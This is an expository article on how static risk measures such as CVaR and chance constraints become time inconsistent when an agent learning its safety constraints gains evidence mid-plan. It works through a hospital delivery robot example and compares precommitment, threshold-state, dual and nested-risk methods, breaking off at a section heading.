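# Time inconsistency of risk measures when beliefs about constraints change during execution

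## How new evidence can overturn a plan that was optimal when it was made

Time inconsistency occurs when a decision maker picks the best available plan but later judges it no longer the best by the same standard, even though events have followed a course the plan provided for. Economists first studied the problem in people who resolve to start saving next year but then spend when next year comes. Common measures of risk can produce it even in an agent whose tastes never change, simply because the agent learns something while carrying out the plan.

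An agent that has inferred its safety rules is very likely to learn more about them while carrying out a plan. Its designers could not write down every rule, so they let it infer the rules from demonstrations or corrections, which leaves it with a set of probabilities about what the rules are. Suppose a delivery robot in a hospital has watched porters push trolleys down a corridor, always keeping off one strip of floor. The strip may be off limits because there is something delicate underneath, or the porters may simply have had no reason to go there. The robot makes a plan that allows for both possibilities, and the plan is to cross the strip even if there is tape around it. Halfway down the corridor, the robot sees yellow tape around the strip. This is weak evidence that the strip is off limits, since old tape tends to stay on floors long after anyone needs it. The robot now has to decide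 whether it should still cross.

### The terms

The robot's *constraint posterior* is its current probability distribution over which constraint is the true one. Bayes' rule updates it as evidence arrives. Suppose that after the demonstrations, the robot assigns a probability of 0.01 to the strip being off limits. Off-limits strips always have tape around them, as do one in eleven harmless strips. The probability of finding tape is then 0.01 + 0.99/11 = 0.1. If the robot finds tape, the probability that the strip is off limits rises to 0.01/0.1 = 0.1. If there is no tape, it drops to zero.

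This kind of uncertainty is epistemic, meaning that it comes from a lack of knowledge and more data can reduce it. Rigter (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, distinguishes it from aleatoric uncertainty, the chance variation that remains however much the agent knows. Rigter also describes a standard way to plan under epistemic uncertainty, which is to include the agent's belief in the problem's state. A plan can then specify in advance what to do after each possible observation. One such plan is "Cross if there is no tape, and creep across if there is", so the robot has foreseen that there might be tape.

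A *chance constraint* is a requirement that the probability of violating the constraint be at most a stated limit, written δ. It takes account of how often things go wrong and ignores how badly. *Conditional value at risk*, or CVaR, takes in both. It is the average cost over the worst α share of outcomes. For a random cost Z, Shapiro and Li (2026), in *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization*, give the formula

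CVaR(Z) = min over u of { u + E[(Z − u)⁺] / α }

where E is the expected value and (Z − u)⁺ is the amount by which the cost exceeds u, or zero if it does not. The best u is the threshold at which the worst α share begins, and the second term adds the average overshoot within that share. A smaller α is more cautious. At α = 1 CVaR is the ordinary mean, and as α goes to 0 it approaches the worst case. (Many papers use the letter for the confidence level, 1 minus this α. Their figures appear here converted.)

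A *static* risk measure scores the total cost of an episode once, at the start. *Conditional risk* is the same score recomputed later, given everything the agent has seen by then.

Dynamic programming, the method of solving a long decision problem backwards from its final step, rests on a principle that Richard Bellman stated in 1957. Whatever the first decision and wherever it leads, "the remaining decisions must constitute an optimal policy" for the situation that results. Shapiro and Pichler (2016), in *Time and Dynamic Consistency of Risk Averse Stochastic Programs*, quote the principle but call it quite vague, because it leaves open what "optimal" means at the later stage. For an agent that minimises average cost, it is natural to take the average again, given what has happened. For an agent that minimises CVaR, it seems just as natural to take CVaR again with the same α, but this can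 lead to time inconsistency.

### A tree in which the ranking reverses

With probability 0.9 there is no tape, and the robot rolls straight across the strip at a cost of 0. With probability 0.1 there is tape, and the robot has two options.

- **X:** creep across the strip. With probability 0.9 the strip is harmless and the only cost is the delay, 4. With probability 0.1 it is off limits and the cost is 20.
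- **Y:** turn back and go round, at a cost of 7 for certain.

The robot minimises CVaR with α = 0.1, so it looks at the worst tenth of outcomes.

At the start, a plan to do X after tape gives a total cost of 0 with probability 0.9, 4 with probability 0.09, and 20 with probability 0.01. The last two outcomes make up exactly the worst tenth, and their average is (0.09 × 4 + 0.01 × 20)/0.1 = 5.6. (The formula gives the same value with u = 4: 4 + 0.01 × 16/0.1 = 5.6.) A plan to do Y after tape has a cost of 7 throughout the worst tenth, so it scores 7, and the robot therefore plans to do X.

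Now the robot meets the tape. This rules out the journeys without tape, so the distribution for X is now 4 with probability 0.9 and 20 with probability 0.1. The worst tenth of that distribution contains only the outcome of 20, so X scores 20. Y still scores 7, so Y is now the better choice.

A few other standards applied to the same tree show how particular this is.

| Standard | X at the start | Y at the start | X after tape | Y after tape |
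|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean cost (α = 1) | 0.56 | 0.7 | 5.6 | 7 |
| CVaR, α = 0.1 | 5.6 | 7 | 20 | 7 |
| Worst case | 20 | 7 | 20 | 7 |
| Probability of violation | 0.01 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |

The mean favours X both times and the worst case favours Y both times. Only CVaR, which lies between them, changes sides.

In the bottom row, Y ranks first on probability of violation both before and after the tape, so minimising that probability causes no conflict, but using it as a limit does. Suppose the robot minimises mean cost subject to δ = 0.05. At the start, X has the lower mean cost and a 1% chance of violation, which is within the limit. After the tape, X has a 10% chance of violation, so it is no longer allowed if the robot applies the same 5% limit again. A chance constraint can therefore overturn a plan, as CVaR does, but by ruling the plan out instead of giving it a worse score.

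*Two steps to risk sensitivity* (Gagne and Dayan, 2021) contains a tree with the same structure, but with rewards instead of costs. At the start, with α = 0.1, the riskier plan has a CVaR of 0.7, compared with 0 for the safer one. In the unlucky state, which the agent reaches one time in ten, the riskier choice has a CVaR of −2, compared with 0 for the safer one, so the agent abandons its plan.

### Why it happens

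When the plan is scored from the start, the tape branch makes up the whole tail of bad outcomes, because its probability is 0.1 and α is also 0.1. CVaR averages over the tail, so the start score within the branch is the mean, 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 20 = 5.6. A robot that is cautious about the journey as a whole is therefore risk neutral about what to do once it meets tape. Gagne and Dayan say of their own tree that the original plan treats the unlucky state as if α there were 1.0, not 0.1.

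After the robot encounters the tape, it applies α = 0.1 to a much smaller set of futures. This branch had a probability of 0.1 at the start, so its worst tenth had a probability of only 0.01. The same α therefore sets a much stricter standard than it did at the start.

If the costs and odds inside the tape branch stay fixed, whether the plan reverses depends on p, the probability of meeting tape. When p is at least 0.1, the start score is 4 + 16p for X and 7 for Y, so the two are equal at p = 3/16, or about 0.19. Below 0.1, both scores shrink in proportion to p, and X still scores better. If p is above 3/16, the robot plans Y and has no reason to switch later. If p is below 3/16, the robot plans X but prefers Y once it meets tape. The plan is therefore overturned when the bad news is rarer. This is a problem for an agent with a well-learned constraint, since most of the bad news it can still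 receive is rare.

The same problem can occur in the good branch, where there is no tape. If the cost of that journey rises from 0 to 3, plan X still scores 5.6, because the worst tenth has not changed. The robot could waste 3 units on nine journeys out of ten and its plan would still be optimal by its own measure. The waste would affect the score only after the robot had seen that there was no tape. Shapiro and Pichler explain that this happens because CVaR is not strictly monotone, meaning that some outcomes can get worse without making the score worse. They also note that a weighted mix of CVaR and the mean is strictly monotone.

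The mix stops the waste but not the reversals. In *Time Consistency and Risk Averse Dynamic Decision Models*, Rudloff, Street and Valladão (2014) consider an investor who weights the mean and CVaR equally, with α = 0.05. In each of two periods, the investor can hold a safe asset with zero return and a risky one that either doubles or halves with equal probability. With starting wealth of 1, the best plan is to split the money evenly, then move everything into the safe asset if the price falls or into the risky one if it rises. But when the price does rise, the investor solves the problem again and puts everything into the safe asset. The original plan maximized the mean after a rise without regard to risk, because the worst outcome was a final wealth of 0.75 after a fall, and holding only the risky asset after a rise could not push wealth below that. Once the price has risen, the fall is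 no longer possible, so risk matters again.

Rudloff and colleagues also measured the loss by scoring what the investor actually ends up doing by the original objective and comparing it with the plan's score. In this example the plan scores about 1.03 and the resulting behaviour about 0.94, a loss of 9.09%. Leaving the money in the safe asset throughout would have scored 1. The investor took a risk in the first period because the plan included a gamble in the second, but then didn't take that gamble. The loss ranged from zero to about 68% over horizons of two to ten periods and various weights on CVaR. It was zero when all the weight was on the mean and, in this example, also when all the weight was on CVaR, because the investor then never left the safe asset.

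### Consistent evaluations and consistent policies

Boda and Filar (2006), in *Time Consistent Dynamic Risk Measures*, based a test of time consistency on Bellman's principle and gave a multistage example in which CVaR fails it. They proposed replacing CVaR with the target-percentile risk measure, which is based on the probability of missing a fixed target. This measure passes the test for the same reason that the bottom row of the table never changes sides. A probability is the mean of a variable that is 1 if the bad event happens and 0 if it does not, and means computed at different times agree, provided the agent keeps track of how much of the target is left.

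Since then the phrase "time consistency" has carried two meanings, and the difference between them matters.

One meaning of time consistency concerns evaluations. *Process-Based Risk Measures and Risk-Averse Control of Discrete-Time Systems* (2014) compares two streams of cost. If they have the same cost now and one has the lower risk in future, that one should also have the lower risk now. This condition can fail even when there is no decision to make. The other meaning concerns policies. *Controlled Markov Chains with AVaR Criteria for Unbounded Costs* (2015) sets out a version in which a policy that is optimal over the whole period must also be optimal over every later part of it.

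The robot shows both a policy failure and an evaluation failure. The policy failure is the switch from X to Y. The evaluation failure is that the robot ranks Y below X today, even though Y will never be worse tomorrow and will sometimes be better. Without tape, the two plans will be equal, at 0 each. With tape, Y will be better, at 7 against 20 for X.

*Equivalence Between Time Consistency and Nested Formula* (Gérard, De Lara and Chancelier, 2019) reduces the evaluation test to its minimum, which requires only that two futures with the same beginning and the same score tomorrow also score the same today. CVaR fails even this test in an example with α = 0.5 and four equally likely outcomes, grouped in two pairs. The first prospect costs 3 or 3 in the first pair and 2 or 1 in the second. The other costs 1 or 3 in the first pair and 2 or 2 in the second. Once the agent knows which pair it is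 in, the prospects tie, at 3 in the first pair and 2 in the second, but beforehand the first prospect scores 3 and the other scores 2.5.

An agent can have consistent evaluations and still follow an inconsistent policy. Shapiro and Pichler show this with the worst-case measure. An agent will reach either a mild state or a severe one and must then pick a number between 1 and 2. Its loss is that number in the mild state and four times that number in the severe one. Picking 1 in both states has a worst-case loss of 4, and so does picking 2 in the mild state and 1 in the severe one, so both plans are optimal at the start. But if the agent follows the second plan and reaches the mild state, it will lose 2 when it could lose 1. Shapiro and Pichler prove that consistent evaluations guarantee a consistent policy if the optimal policy is unique. If there are ties, the guarantee needs the stricter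 condition that a strict improvement tomorrow always counts as a strict improvement today.

Both tests depend on which measure the agent uses later. Shapiro and Li note that static CVaR formulations are not time consistent but nested ones are. They also show that, under mild conditions, one can construct conditional risk measures that make a given policy time consistent. The main condition is that no other policy is uniformly better. For example, if the robot uses the mean after it meets tape, plan X scores 5.6 against 7 and the preference does not reverse. Calling a plan time consistent is therefore not very informative unless one knows the later measure and has some reason to accept it.

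One possible reason depends only on what can still happen. Shapiro (2008), in *On a time consistency concept in risk averse multi-stage stochastic programming*, requires that what counts as optimal in a given state should not involve states that can no longer happen. Using the mean after tape breaks this rule, because the only case for it rests on the nine journeys in ten that had no tape. Rudloff and colleagues similarly note that an agent that follows its original equations to the end is consistent, but that its later objective arguably makes no economic sense. On their more practical reading of time consistency, a policy is consistent if and only if the decision maker is actually going to carry out its decisions.

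### Strotz's three agents

That reading goes back to the economist Robert Strotz. In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955), he considered a person who must spread a fixed stock of consumption over time, with no uncertainty. The person gives less weight to pleasures that are further away, and the weights shift as the dates get closer. Strotz showed that the person will stick to the original plan only if the discount rate is constant, the same for next year as for ten years from now. Otherwise, the person will want to change the plan even though everything has gone as expected.

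Strotz described three kinds of people who face this problem. Some do not notice it, so they keep dropping one plan for another and end up on a path they would never have chosen. Strotz called them spendthrifts. Others foresee the problem and bind themselves, as Odysseus did when he had his crew tie him to the mast. This is the strategy of precommitment. The rest foresee it but cannot bind themselves, so they look for "the best plan among those that [they] will actually follow", which Strotz called the strategy of consistent planning.

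Adding one option to the robot's case is enough to separate the three. Before it leaves, the robot can choose between the corridor and a lift through the basement, which always costs 6.

A robot that can bind itself commits to X, so the corridor scores 5.6, which beats the lift's 6. A naive robot also expects to do X and turns down the lift, but it switches to Y when it meets tape. Scored from the start, this behavior gets 7, so the lift would have been better by the robot's own original measure. A robot that plans around its own later choices predicts that it will pick Y if there is tape, so it scores the corridor at 7 and takes the lift.

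By CVaR at the start, the robot that binds itself ranks first and the naive one last. By mean cost, the robot that binds itself still ranks first at 0.56, but the naive one is second at 0.7 and the one that always takes the lift is last at 6. Foresight without the power to commit can therefore raise the mean cost, and whether the increase is worth it depends on how much weight one gives to CVaR at the start.

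Gagne and Dayan compared binding with naivety in a simulated grid. The agent could leave on the right for a reward of 3 or on the left for a loss of 2, and falling off the bottom meant a loss of 15. Any move could slip downwards, and moves to the right slipped twice as often. With α = 0.18, the binding agent, which kept to the risk standard it had at the start, went right from every row, even the one just above the drop. The naive agent, which applied α = 0.18 afresh in every state, also set out to the right, but after a slip it turned back towards the left exit.

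Strotz thought precommitment would be much more common if risk and uncertainty did not lead people to pay for keeping their options open. His model left out uncertainty, but the robot faces a lot of it. The plan already took the tape into account, but committing to X leaves the robot unable to respond well to anything its model left out, such as a kind of tape it has never seen.

There are five main views on what such an agent should do. The first is that it should plan once and keep to both the plan and the limit set at the start, so it would keep X even after the tape. The second is that it should use a nested risk measure, which applies the same one-step measure at every stage to the value of the next stage. It would then score X at 20 and Y at 7 from the outset. The third is that it should replace CVaR with an exponential risk measure or a fixed penalty for each violation, so that its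 standard doesn't change when its beliefs do. The fourth is that it should impose its cost limit again at every belief it might reach, and accept only plans that would still meet the limit after bad news. The fifth is that it should replan with the latest posterior whenever evidence arrives, and treat every earlier plan as provisional.

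## Planning once and keeping the limit set at the start

The first view is that the robot should follow its original plan. It chose plan X knowing that it might meet tape, so meeting tape is no reason to reconsider.

The argument for this starts from the designer's or regulator's request for a limit on whole journeys. Suppose 1,000 robots each make the trip in a different hospital, and the odds in their model are right. About 100 of them will meet tape and creep across, and about 10 of those will cross a strip that is off limits. The 100 highest-cost journeys will have an average cost of 5.6, which is the CVaR, and 10 violations in 1,000 journeys is 1%, well below the 5% limit. Anyone who later learned which strips were off limits could check both figures against the robots' logs.

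If the robots switch to Y at the tape, the 100 highest-cost journeys cost 7 each, so switching raises the CVaR that the designer chose to minimize. Switching can never lower the CVaR measured at the start, because "set out intending X, then switch" is itself a plan that the robot could have chosen then, and the robot chose the plan with the lowest CVaR. A similar argument applies to the chance constraint. Switching prevents about ten violations but raises the mean cost from 0.56 to 0.7, and a regulator who preferred fewer violations at that higher mean cost could have set a lower δ.

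The 1% predicts about ten violations in 1,000 trips only because the hospitals are different. The strip in any one corridor either is off limits or isn't, so a robot that makes 1,000 trips down the same corridor and learns nothing more from them will commit either no violations or 1,000. The 1% is then the chance that it commits 1,000. A static limit can be read as a frequency across journeys when chance acts independently on each one, but when the uncertainty is about a fixed rule, the frequency only appears across many rules.

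### Fixing the threshold

Bellman's principle fails for CVaR if the robot's state contains only its position and its beliefs. However, the formula for CVaR takes a minimum over the threshold u, and once u is fixed, the remaining problem is to minimise the expected overshoot, which dynamic programming can do. Because the overshoot depends on the total cost of the journey, the state must also include the cost accumulated so far.

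Bäuerle and Ott (2011), in *Markov Decision Processes with Average-Value-at-Risk Criteria*, showed that this reduces the problem to an ordinary Markov decision process, the standard model of step-by-step decisions under chance, with an extended state. (Average value at risk is another name for CVaR.) If s is the ordinary state, including the constraint posterior, and c is the cost so far, the calculation for a journey of T steps is

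V_T(s, c) = (c − u)⁺

V_t(s, c) = min over actions a of E[ V_{t+1}(s′, c + cost of a) ]

lowest CVaR = min over u of { u + V_0(s_0, 0)/α }

The first line scores a finished journey by its overshoot. The second computes the scores of earlier states by working backwards, where s′ is the next state. The third is a search for the best threshold.

In the tape example with u = 0, the overshoot is the whole cost because no cost is negative. After tape, X has an expected overshoot of 5.6 and Y has 7, so the robot picks X. Tape has a probability of 0.1, so V_0 is 0.56 and the score is 0.56/0.1 = 5.6. Any threshold from 0 to 4 gives the same score, and no other threshold gives a better one.

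The robot that reaches the tape with u = 0 in memory therefore still picks X. It doesn't apply α again, because α was already used to choose u. If the robot did recompute CVaR at the tape with α = 0.1, the best threshold would jump to 7 and Y would win. That jump causes the whole reversal. Forsyth (2020), in *Multiperiod Mean Conditional Value at Risk Asset Allocation*, traces time inconsistency in investment problems to the same cause, a recomputed threshold that depends on the date and the investor's wealth at that point.

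The robot's best action can also depend on its cost so far. If the threshold u were 6 instead, a robot that has spent nothing when it meets the tape should turn back, since Y exceeds u by 1 and X exceeds it by an average of 1.4. A robot that has already lost 1 to an earlier delay should creep across, since its total cost would exceed u by 2 with Y and by an average of 1.5 with X. A planner that ignores past costs can't find the best plan, because it can't distinguish between these two robots, which are in the same place with the same beliefs.

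The search over u can also miss the best threshold. In the tape example, the score is 5.6 for thresholds up to 4, rises to 7 at a threshold of about 5.56, stays there until the threshold reaches 7, and then rises again. A search that started at a threshold of 6 and tried small steps in either direction would find no improvement, so it would settle on turning back. Forsyth notes that his own search is not guaranteed to find the best threshold for this reason, and he tested it with a sweep over the whole range.

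Other papers track different quantities in the same way. *Markov Decision Processes with Value-at-Risk Criterion* (2025) minimises the probability that total reward fails to exceed a target. Its state includes how much of the target is left, and the final score is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, so ordinary dynamic programming applies. The same method works for the probability of breaking a constraint. *On Optimizing the Conditional Value-at-Risk of a Maximum Cost* (2021) records the highest cost so far, which suits a designer who cares about the worst moment of a journey rather than the total.

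*Risk-averse autonomous systems* (2021), a survey, notes that methods with an extended state typically need more computation. In *Sample Complexity for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026), each step has a cost between 0 and 1, so the running total after t steps can lie anywhere between 0 and t. The range that the planner has to cover therefore grows with the length of the task.

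### Carrying a risk level instead

CVaR can also be described in terms of an adversary who may change the odds before the journey starts, and this description leads to a different method. The adversary can multiply the probability of any outcome by up to 1/α, as long as the probabilities still add up to 1. The CVaR of a plan is its mean cost under the worst odds the adversary can set. With α = 0.1, the largest factor is 10, which is just enough to make tape certain. When tape is certain, plan X has a mean cost of 5.6.

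In 2015 Yinlam Chow and colleagues turned this description, known as the dual, into a planning method. The state carries a risk level y, which starts at α. At each step the adversary multiplies the probability P(s′) of each possible next state by a factor ξ(s′) of at most 1/y, and if that state occurs, the risk level becomes y times the factor. In terms of costs, the recursion is

V(s, y) = min over a of { cost of a + max over ξ of Σ P(s′) ξ(s′) V(s′, y ξ(s′)) }

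A precommitted agent becomes less cautious after bad luck and more cautious after good luck. In the tape example, the factor for tape is 10, so if there is tape, the risk level rises from 0.1 to 1. CVaR at level 1 is the mean, and the robot picks X. The factor for no tape is 0, so if there is no tape, the level drops to 0, which is the worst-case standard.

This method became popular because the risk level always lies between 0 and 1, however long the task, so a planner can cover its range with a fixed grid. The method also seemed to solve the problem for every starting α in a single run.

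*On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) shows that the method can miss the best plan however fine the grid is. In its counterexample, outcomes are rewards and α = 0.5. An agent starts in one of two states with equal probability. In the second state it receives 10. In the first it can take a certain 0 or gamble, losing 50 with probability 0.4 and winning 100 with probability 0.6. If it takes the certain 0, the worst half of its outcomes are all 0, so its CVaR is 0. If it gambles, the worst half consists of the loss of 50, with overall probability 0.2, and outcomes of 10 for the remaining 0.3, so its CVaR is −14. The best achievable CVaR is 0, but the method gives 4.

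The error comes from reversing the order of the moves. In the real problem, the agent chooses a plan and the adversary then sets the worst odds for it. In the method, the adversary sets the odds first and the agent picks its best reply in each state. If the adversary put all the weight on the first state, the risk level there would be 1, and the agent would gamble for a mean of 40. The adversary therefore puts a weight of only 0.6 on that state. At the resulting risk level of 0.6, the gamble and the certain 0 both score 0, and the remaining weight of 0.4 on the second state contributes 4, for a total that no actual plan achieves. Because the two actions tie at that point, the calculation also gives the agent no reason to avoid the gamble, whose true score is −14.

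The tape example doesn't have this problem. Whether the robot picks X or Y, more weight on tape means a higher cost, so the adversary puts all the weight there and the order of moves makes no difference. Hau and colleagues also prove that the method gives the right score for a fixed plan, as long as the plan's actions don't depend on the risk level. Their counterexample doesn't affect methods that keep track of the cost accumulated so far.

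Godbout and Durand (2025) prove in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* that the value the method assigns to a plan is never worse than the plan's true CVaR, so any error makes the plan look safer than it is. The value is exact only if one can assign every point in the episode a risk level that fits both the adversary's true worst odds and the plan's actions.

They demonstrate this on a version of the same problem with a third action in the first state. Starting from α = 0.5, the method keeps the risk level at 0.5 and takes the certain outcome of 0. But under that plan the worst half of outcomes lies entirely in the first state, so the true risk level there is 1, and at level 1 the method's policy would gamble. No risk level is consistent with what the agent does. The best plan at α = 0.5 takes the third action, which the method misses.

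A better algorithm of the same kind would not fully solve this. Godbout and Durand show that agents starting at α = 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 should all arrive in the first state with a risk level of 0.5, and that each should then take a different action. A policy that depends only on the state and the risk level cannot assign them different actions. They advise solving for one starting level at a time, as the threshold method already does. They still see practical value in the dual method because its range is bounded. But its errors always make a plan look better than it is, so a designer who uses it for a safety limit would be wise to evaluate the finished plan separately, for instance by simulating it many times.

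### Adding the constraint posterior

Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2021), in *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*, applied static CVaR to an agent that learns about its environment as it acts. The agent starts with a prior over possible environments. Its state includes the full history of what it has done and seen, which together with the prior determines its current belief.

One example is an automated taxi that has to choose a route each day. It can learn how busy the roads are by driving, but it can't predict the traffic lights however much it drives. The route through the centre is the fastest on average, but it occasionally takes extremely long when bad traffic coincides with bad luck at the lights. Earlier methods for uncertain environments would guard only against the uncertainty about traffic and average over the randomness of the lights, whereas the CVaR of the total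 cost accounts for both.

Rigter and colleagues prove this by splitting the adversary's budget between changes to the prior and changes to the chance events within each environment. The factors by which the adversary changes the probabilities along any history can multiply to at most 1/α. Their proof concerns unknown transition probabilities, but the same arithmetic applies to the tape example, where the limit is 10. The adversary raises the prior probability that the strip is off limits from 0.01 to 0.1, which uses the whole factor of 10. The prior probability that the strip is harmless falls from 0.99 to 0.9, a factor of about 0.91. The adversary can therefore also raise the probability of tape on a harmless strip from 1/11 to 1, a factor of 11, which brings the product to 10 again.

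This helps explain why the precommitted robot doesn't change its plan when it sees the tape. It planned as though tape were certain and the strip had a 10% chance of being off limits. When it sees the tape, its actual posterior probability that the strip is off limits rises to 10%, which the plan had already assumed.

Rigter and colleagues compute a plan by setting up a game between the agent and the adversary. The number of possible histories grows exponentially, so they use Monte Carlo tree search, which samples promising lines of play. Because the adversary's options are continuous, they use Bayesian optimisation to choose which of its moves to try. The method significantly outperformed the baselines on two test domains.

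However, the game uses the same recursion as Chow's method, and Hau and colleagues list it among the approaches whose optimality their counterexample refutes. The result about splitting the budget still holds, since it concerns a fixed plan, and so does the measured advantage over the baselines, but the search may converge to a suboptimal plan. The threshold method would avoid this problem with little extra memory, because the agent already stores its full history and can add up its cost so far from that. The planner would still have to repeat the whole search for each candidate u, which could take a lot of computation.

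### What precommitted agents do in simulations

Gagne and Dayan also ran an agent with a nested risk measure in the simulated grid where they compared binding with naivety at α = 0.18. That agent headed for the left exit from the start, accepting a loss of 2, and never tried for the goal. The three agents behaved more alike at much higher or lower values of α.

The same grid provides an awkward case for precommitment. The binding agent keeps heading for the goal after it has slipped to the bottom row, but an agent that starts in that row with the same α heads for the exit. They act differently in the same square, with the same odds, only because they started in different places. A defender of precommitment can reply that the designer set the limit for episodes with a particular starting point, and that the first agent's risky moves are part of what that limit allowed. Somebody then has to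 decide what counts as an episode, because a limit on each journey and a limit on each day's work can require different behaviour in the same place.

Gagne and Dayan's companion paper, *Catastrophe, Compounding & Consistency in Choice* (2021), uses a second grid, where the agent must travel from the bottom left to a goal on the right without falling into a pit along the bottom row. The nested agent climbs straight to the top before it crosses. The precommitted agent takes a riskier route at first, then keeps further from the pit towards the end. The naive agent is less cautious than the nested one and doesn't become more careful late in the journey.

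The precommitted agent grows more cautious because its risk level changes. In the paper's simpler case, an agent has a 5% chance of failing at each step and receives a reward only if it survives them all. Its risk level starts at α = 0.3 and falls to 0.26 after one successful step and 0.22 after two. Gagne and Dayan call this an inverted "house money" effect, after gamblers' tendency to take bigger risks with money they have just won. They computed the precommitted policies in both grids with Chow's method, so the exact paths may not be optimal, but the simple case doesn't depend on that method because the agent has no choices to make.

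Forsyth uses simulations to measure the difference between precommitment and Strotz's consistent planning. A 35-year-old starts with nothing, saves $20,000 a year for 30 years, and once a year divides the money between US stocks and Treasury bills, without borrowing or selling short. Forsyth fitted the market model to data from 1926 to 2017 and simulated each strategy 2.56 million times. The precommitted investor maximises a weighted sum of the mean and CVaR of final wealth, as judged at the start, with α = 0.05. The time-consistent investor recalculates the same kind of objective every year and plans around what they will want in later years. A third investor keeps 40% in stocks. Forsyth chose the weights on the mean so that all three would have about the same median final wealth.

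| Strategy | Average of worst 5% | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precommitted | 683 | 1,067 | 2,433 |
| Time-consistent | 530 | 1,079 | 1,341 |
| Constant 40% in stocks | 598 | 1,084 | 1,162 |

The figures are final wealth in thousands of dollars after inflation, so higher is better. The investor paid in 600 in total. As expected, the precommitted strategy has the best tail, since it is the only one that maximises an objective judged from the start without requiring that the investor still prefer the plan later. Consistent planning did worse in the tail than even the constant mix, which doesn't try to control tail risk, and this counts against it more than losing to the precommitted strategy does.

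Forsyth explains that the time-consistent investor always measures the tail relative to current wealth. Investors who have grown rich and those who have fallen behind both worry about losing part of what they now have, so they invest in much the same way. He proves that with a lump sum and no later contributions, the time-consistent investor's share in stocks depends only on the date. The precommitted investor keeps a threshold of about $807,000 throughout and can respond to being ahead of it or behind it.

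The numerical solution for the time-consistent strategy was less accurate, with an error of perhaps 9%. Forsyth estimates that an exact solution would have a worst-5% average of about 540 and a median of about 990, which would not change the ranking. The precommitted strategy took 548 seconds in total to compute, even though it required a search over thresholds, while the time-consistent strategy took 7,152 seconds on the finest grid.

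He concludes that there is "little to be gained from enforcing time consistency". That seems right for this investor, but the study covers only one way of enforcing consistency, and nested risk measures are another. The investor also knows the market's odds from the start and never revises them, so the results don't show how a fixed threshold performs when the agent is still learning the risks.

### Whether the later agent will comply

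The standard objection to precommitment is that nothing makes the later agent follow the original plan. If the robot at the tape still cares about CVaR at α = 0.1, it will prefer Y, and its earlier plan may not matter to it. Forsyth reports that many researchers have called precommitted investment strategies "nonimplementable" for this reason.

He replies that the same strategy is best for a different objective, which keeps the threshold fixed and penalises any shortfall below it, with the same weight on the mean. That objective is an ordinary expected value, so an investor who holds it can solve the problem again at any time and get the same plan. Bäuerle and Ott also give their solution a time-consistent interpretation.

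A person might find it hard to keep to a threshold set thirty years ago, but a machine can store it. In addition to its usual state, the robot needs to store only u and the cost so far, and it can then replan at any time. At the tape, with u = 0, it will compare 5.6 with 7 and choose X again, without anything binding it to the original plan. The main practical risk is a software error. If the planning module takes α as its setting instead of u, it will compute a new threshold at the tape and the robot will turn back.

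Forsyth accepts that fixing the threshold changes the objective, and that the strategy is no longer mean-CVaR efficient when judged at later dates. This will not satisfy someone who thinks the robot should use CVaR as its risk measure at every moment.

A stored threshold is also unreliable if the odds used to compute it were wrong. Suppose the robot should have expected tape on half of its journeys, with the odds after tape unchanged. With the correct figure, X would have scored 12 at the start and Y only 7, so the robot would have planned to turn back. But a robot that still has u = 0 stored will keep choosing X.

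## Nested risk measures that judge every stage by the same recursion

A robot that stores its threshold still takes an action at the tape that it would reject if it recomputed its CVaR there. The second view avoids this conflict by changing the initial score to include the score the robot will use later.

The calculation starts at the last stage, where the CVaR after meeting tape is 20 for X and 7 for Y. The robot treats these numbers as certain costs of meeting tape and takes CVaR again at the start. Tape has a probability of 0.1, so it makes up the entire worst tenth of outcomes, and the two plans again score 20 and 7. The robot therefore plans Y. If it meets tape, Y still scores better, so it turns back as planned. However, it gives up X, the plan with the lowest static CVaR, which is 5.6 compared with 7 for Y.

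The argument for accepting this drawback is that a plan is only useful if the robot will carry it out. If each stage's score is computed from the next stage's score, no later evaluation can disagree with an earlier one. The robot can replan at any point, or restart halfway down the corridor with no memory of its journey, and still do what its designer saw in the original plan. Rudloff and colleagues' investor lost up to 68% of the planned score by not following the plan. An agent that uses a nested risk measure has no such gap, at least when scored by that measure.

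### From consistency to a recursion

Nesting follows from three modest assumptions. The first is consistency of evaluations: if one plan scores at least as high as another in every state tomorrow, it also scores at least as high today. The second is translation: adding a cost the agent already knows about raises the score by exactly that cost. The third is that a cost of zero scores zero.

Take any uncertain future cost Z. In each state the agent might reach at time t, replace Z with a fixed bill equal to Z's score in that state. By the second and third assumptions, a fixed bill scores exactly its own amount, so Z and the bill tie in every state at time t. By consistency they must also tie at any earlier time s, so

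ρ_s(Z) = ρ_s(ρ_t(Z))

where ρ_t is the score given what the agent knows at time t. Today's score is therefore the score of tomorrow's score. In the tape example, the robot must be able to swap X after tape for a bill of 20 without changing its score at the start. Static CVaR fails this test, because it gives 5.6 before the swap and 20 after it.

Shapiro and Pichler credit this result to Philippe Artzner and colleagues, who published it in 2007. Frank Riedel in 2004 and Andrzej Ruszczyński in 2010 also worked with versions of the consistency condition. Conversely, a measure that satisfies the equation is consistent if it is also monotone, meaning that a higher cost never lowers the score. This is because a higher score tomorrow enters today's calculation as a higher cost.

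The equation leads directly to dynamic programming. If s is the current state and s′ the next one, the best achievable score is

V_t(s) = min over actions a of { cost of a + ρ[ V_{t+1}(s′) ] }

For nested CVaR, ρ includes an optimization over the threshold u, so the agent picks a new threshold in every state. Changing the threshold caused the reversal in the static problem, but the nested score at the start already accounts for these changes.

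The state also no longer has to include the cost so far. By the translation assumption, cost already incurred adds the same amount to the risk of every option, so it doesn't affect the choice between them. Two robots in the same place with the same beliefs therefore act alike, whatever happened on the way.

Shapiro and Pichler interpret the recursion as a series of insurance premiums. At each stage the agent buys insurance for the next period, which also covers the premium due at the end of that period. For plan X, the premium after tape is 20. At the start the robot has a one in ten chance of having to pay that premium, and insuring against this by the same standard also costs 20, even though the plan's mean cost is only 0.56.

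Here too, consistency isn't guaranteed when plans tie. A plan that turns back at the tape but wastes 5 units on every journey without tape still has a nested score of 7, so a search over complete plans for the lowest score at the start could return it. Solving the equation backwards would not return that plan, because it picks the best action in every state, including those that don't affect the score at the start. Shapiro and Pichler prove that any plan found this way is time consistent, and that every time-consistent optimal plan solves the equation.

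### Nesting risk over the constraint posterior

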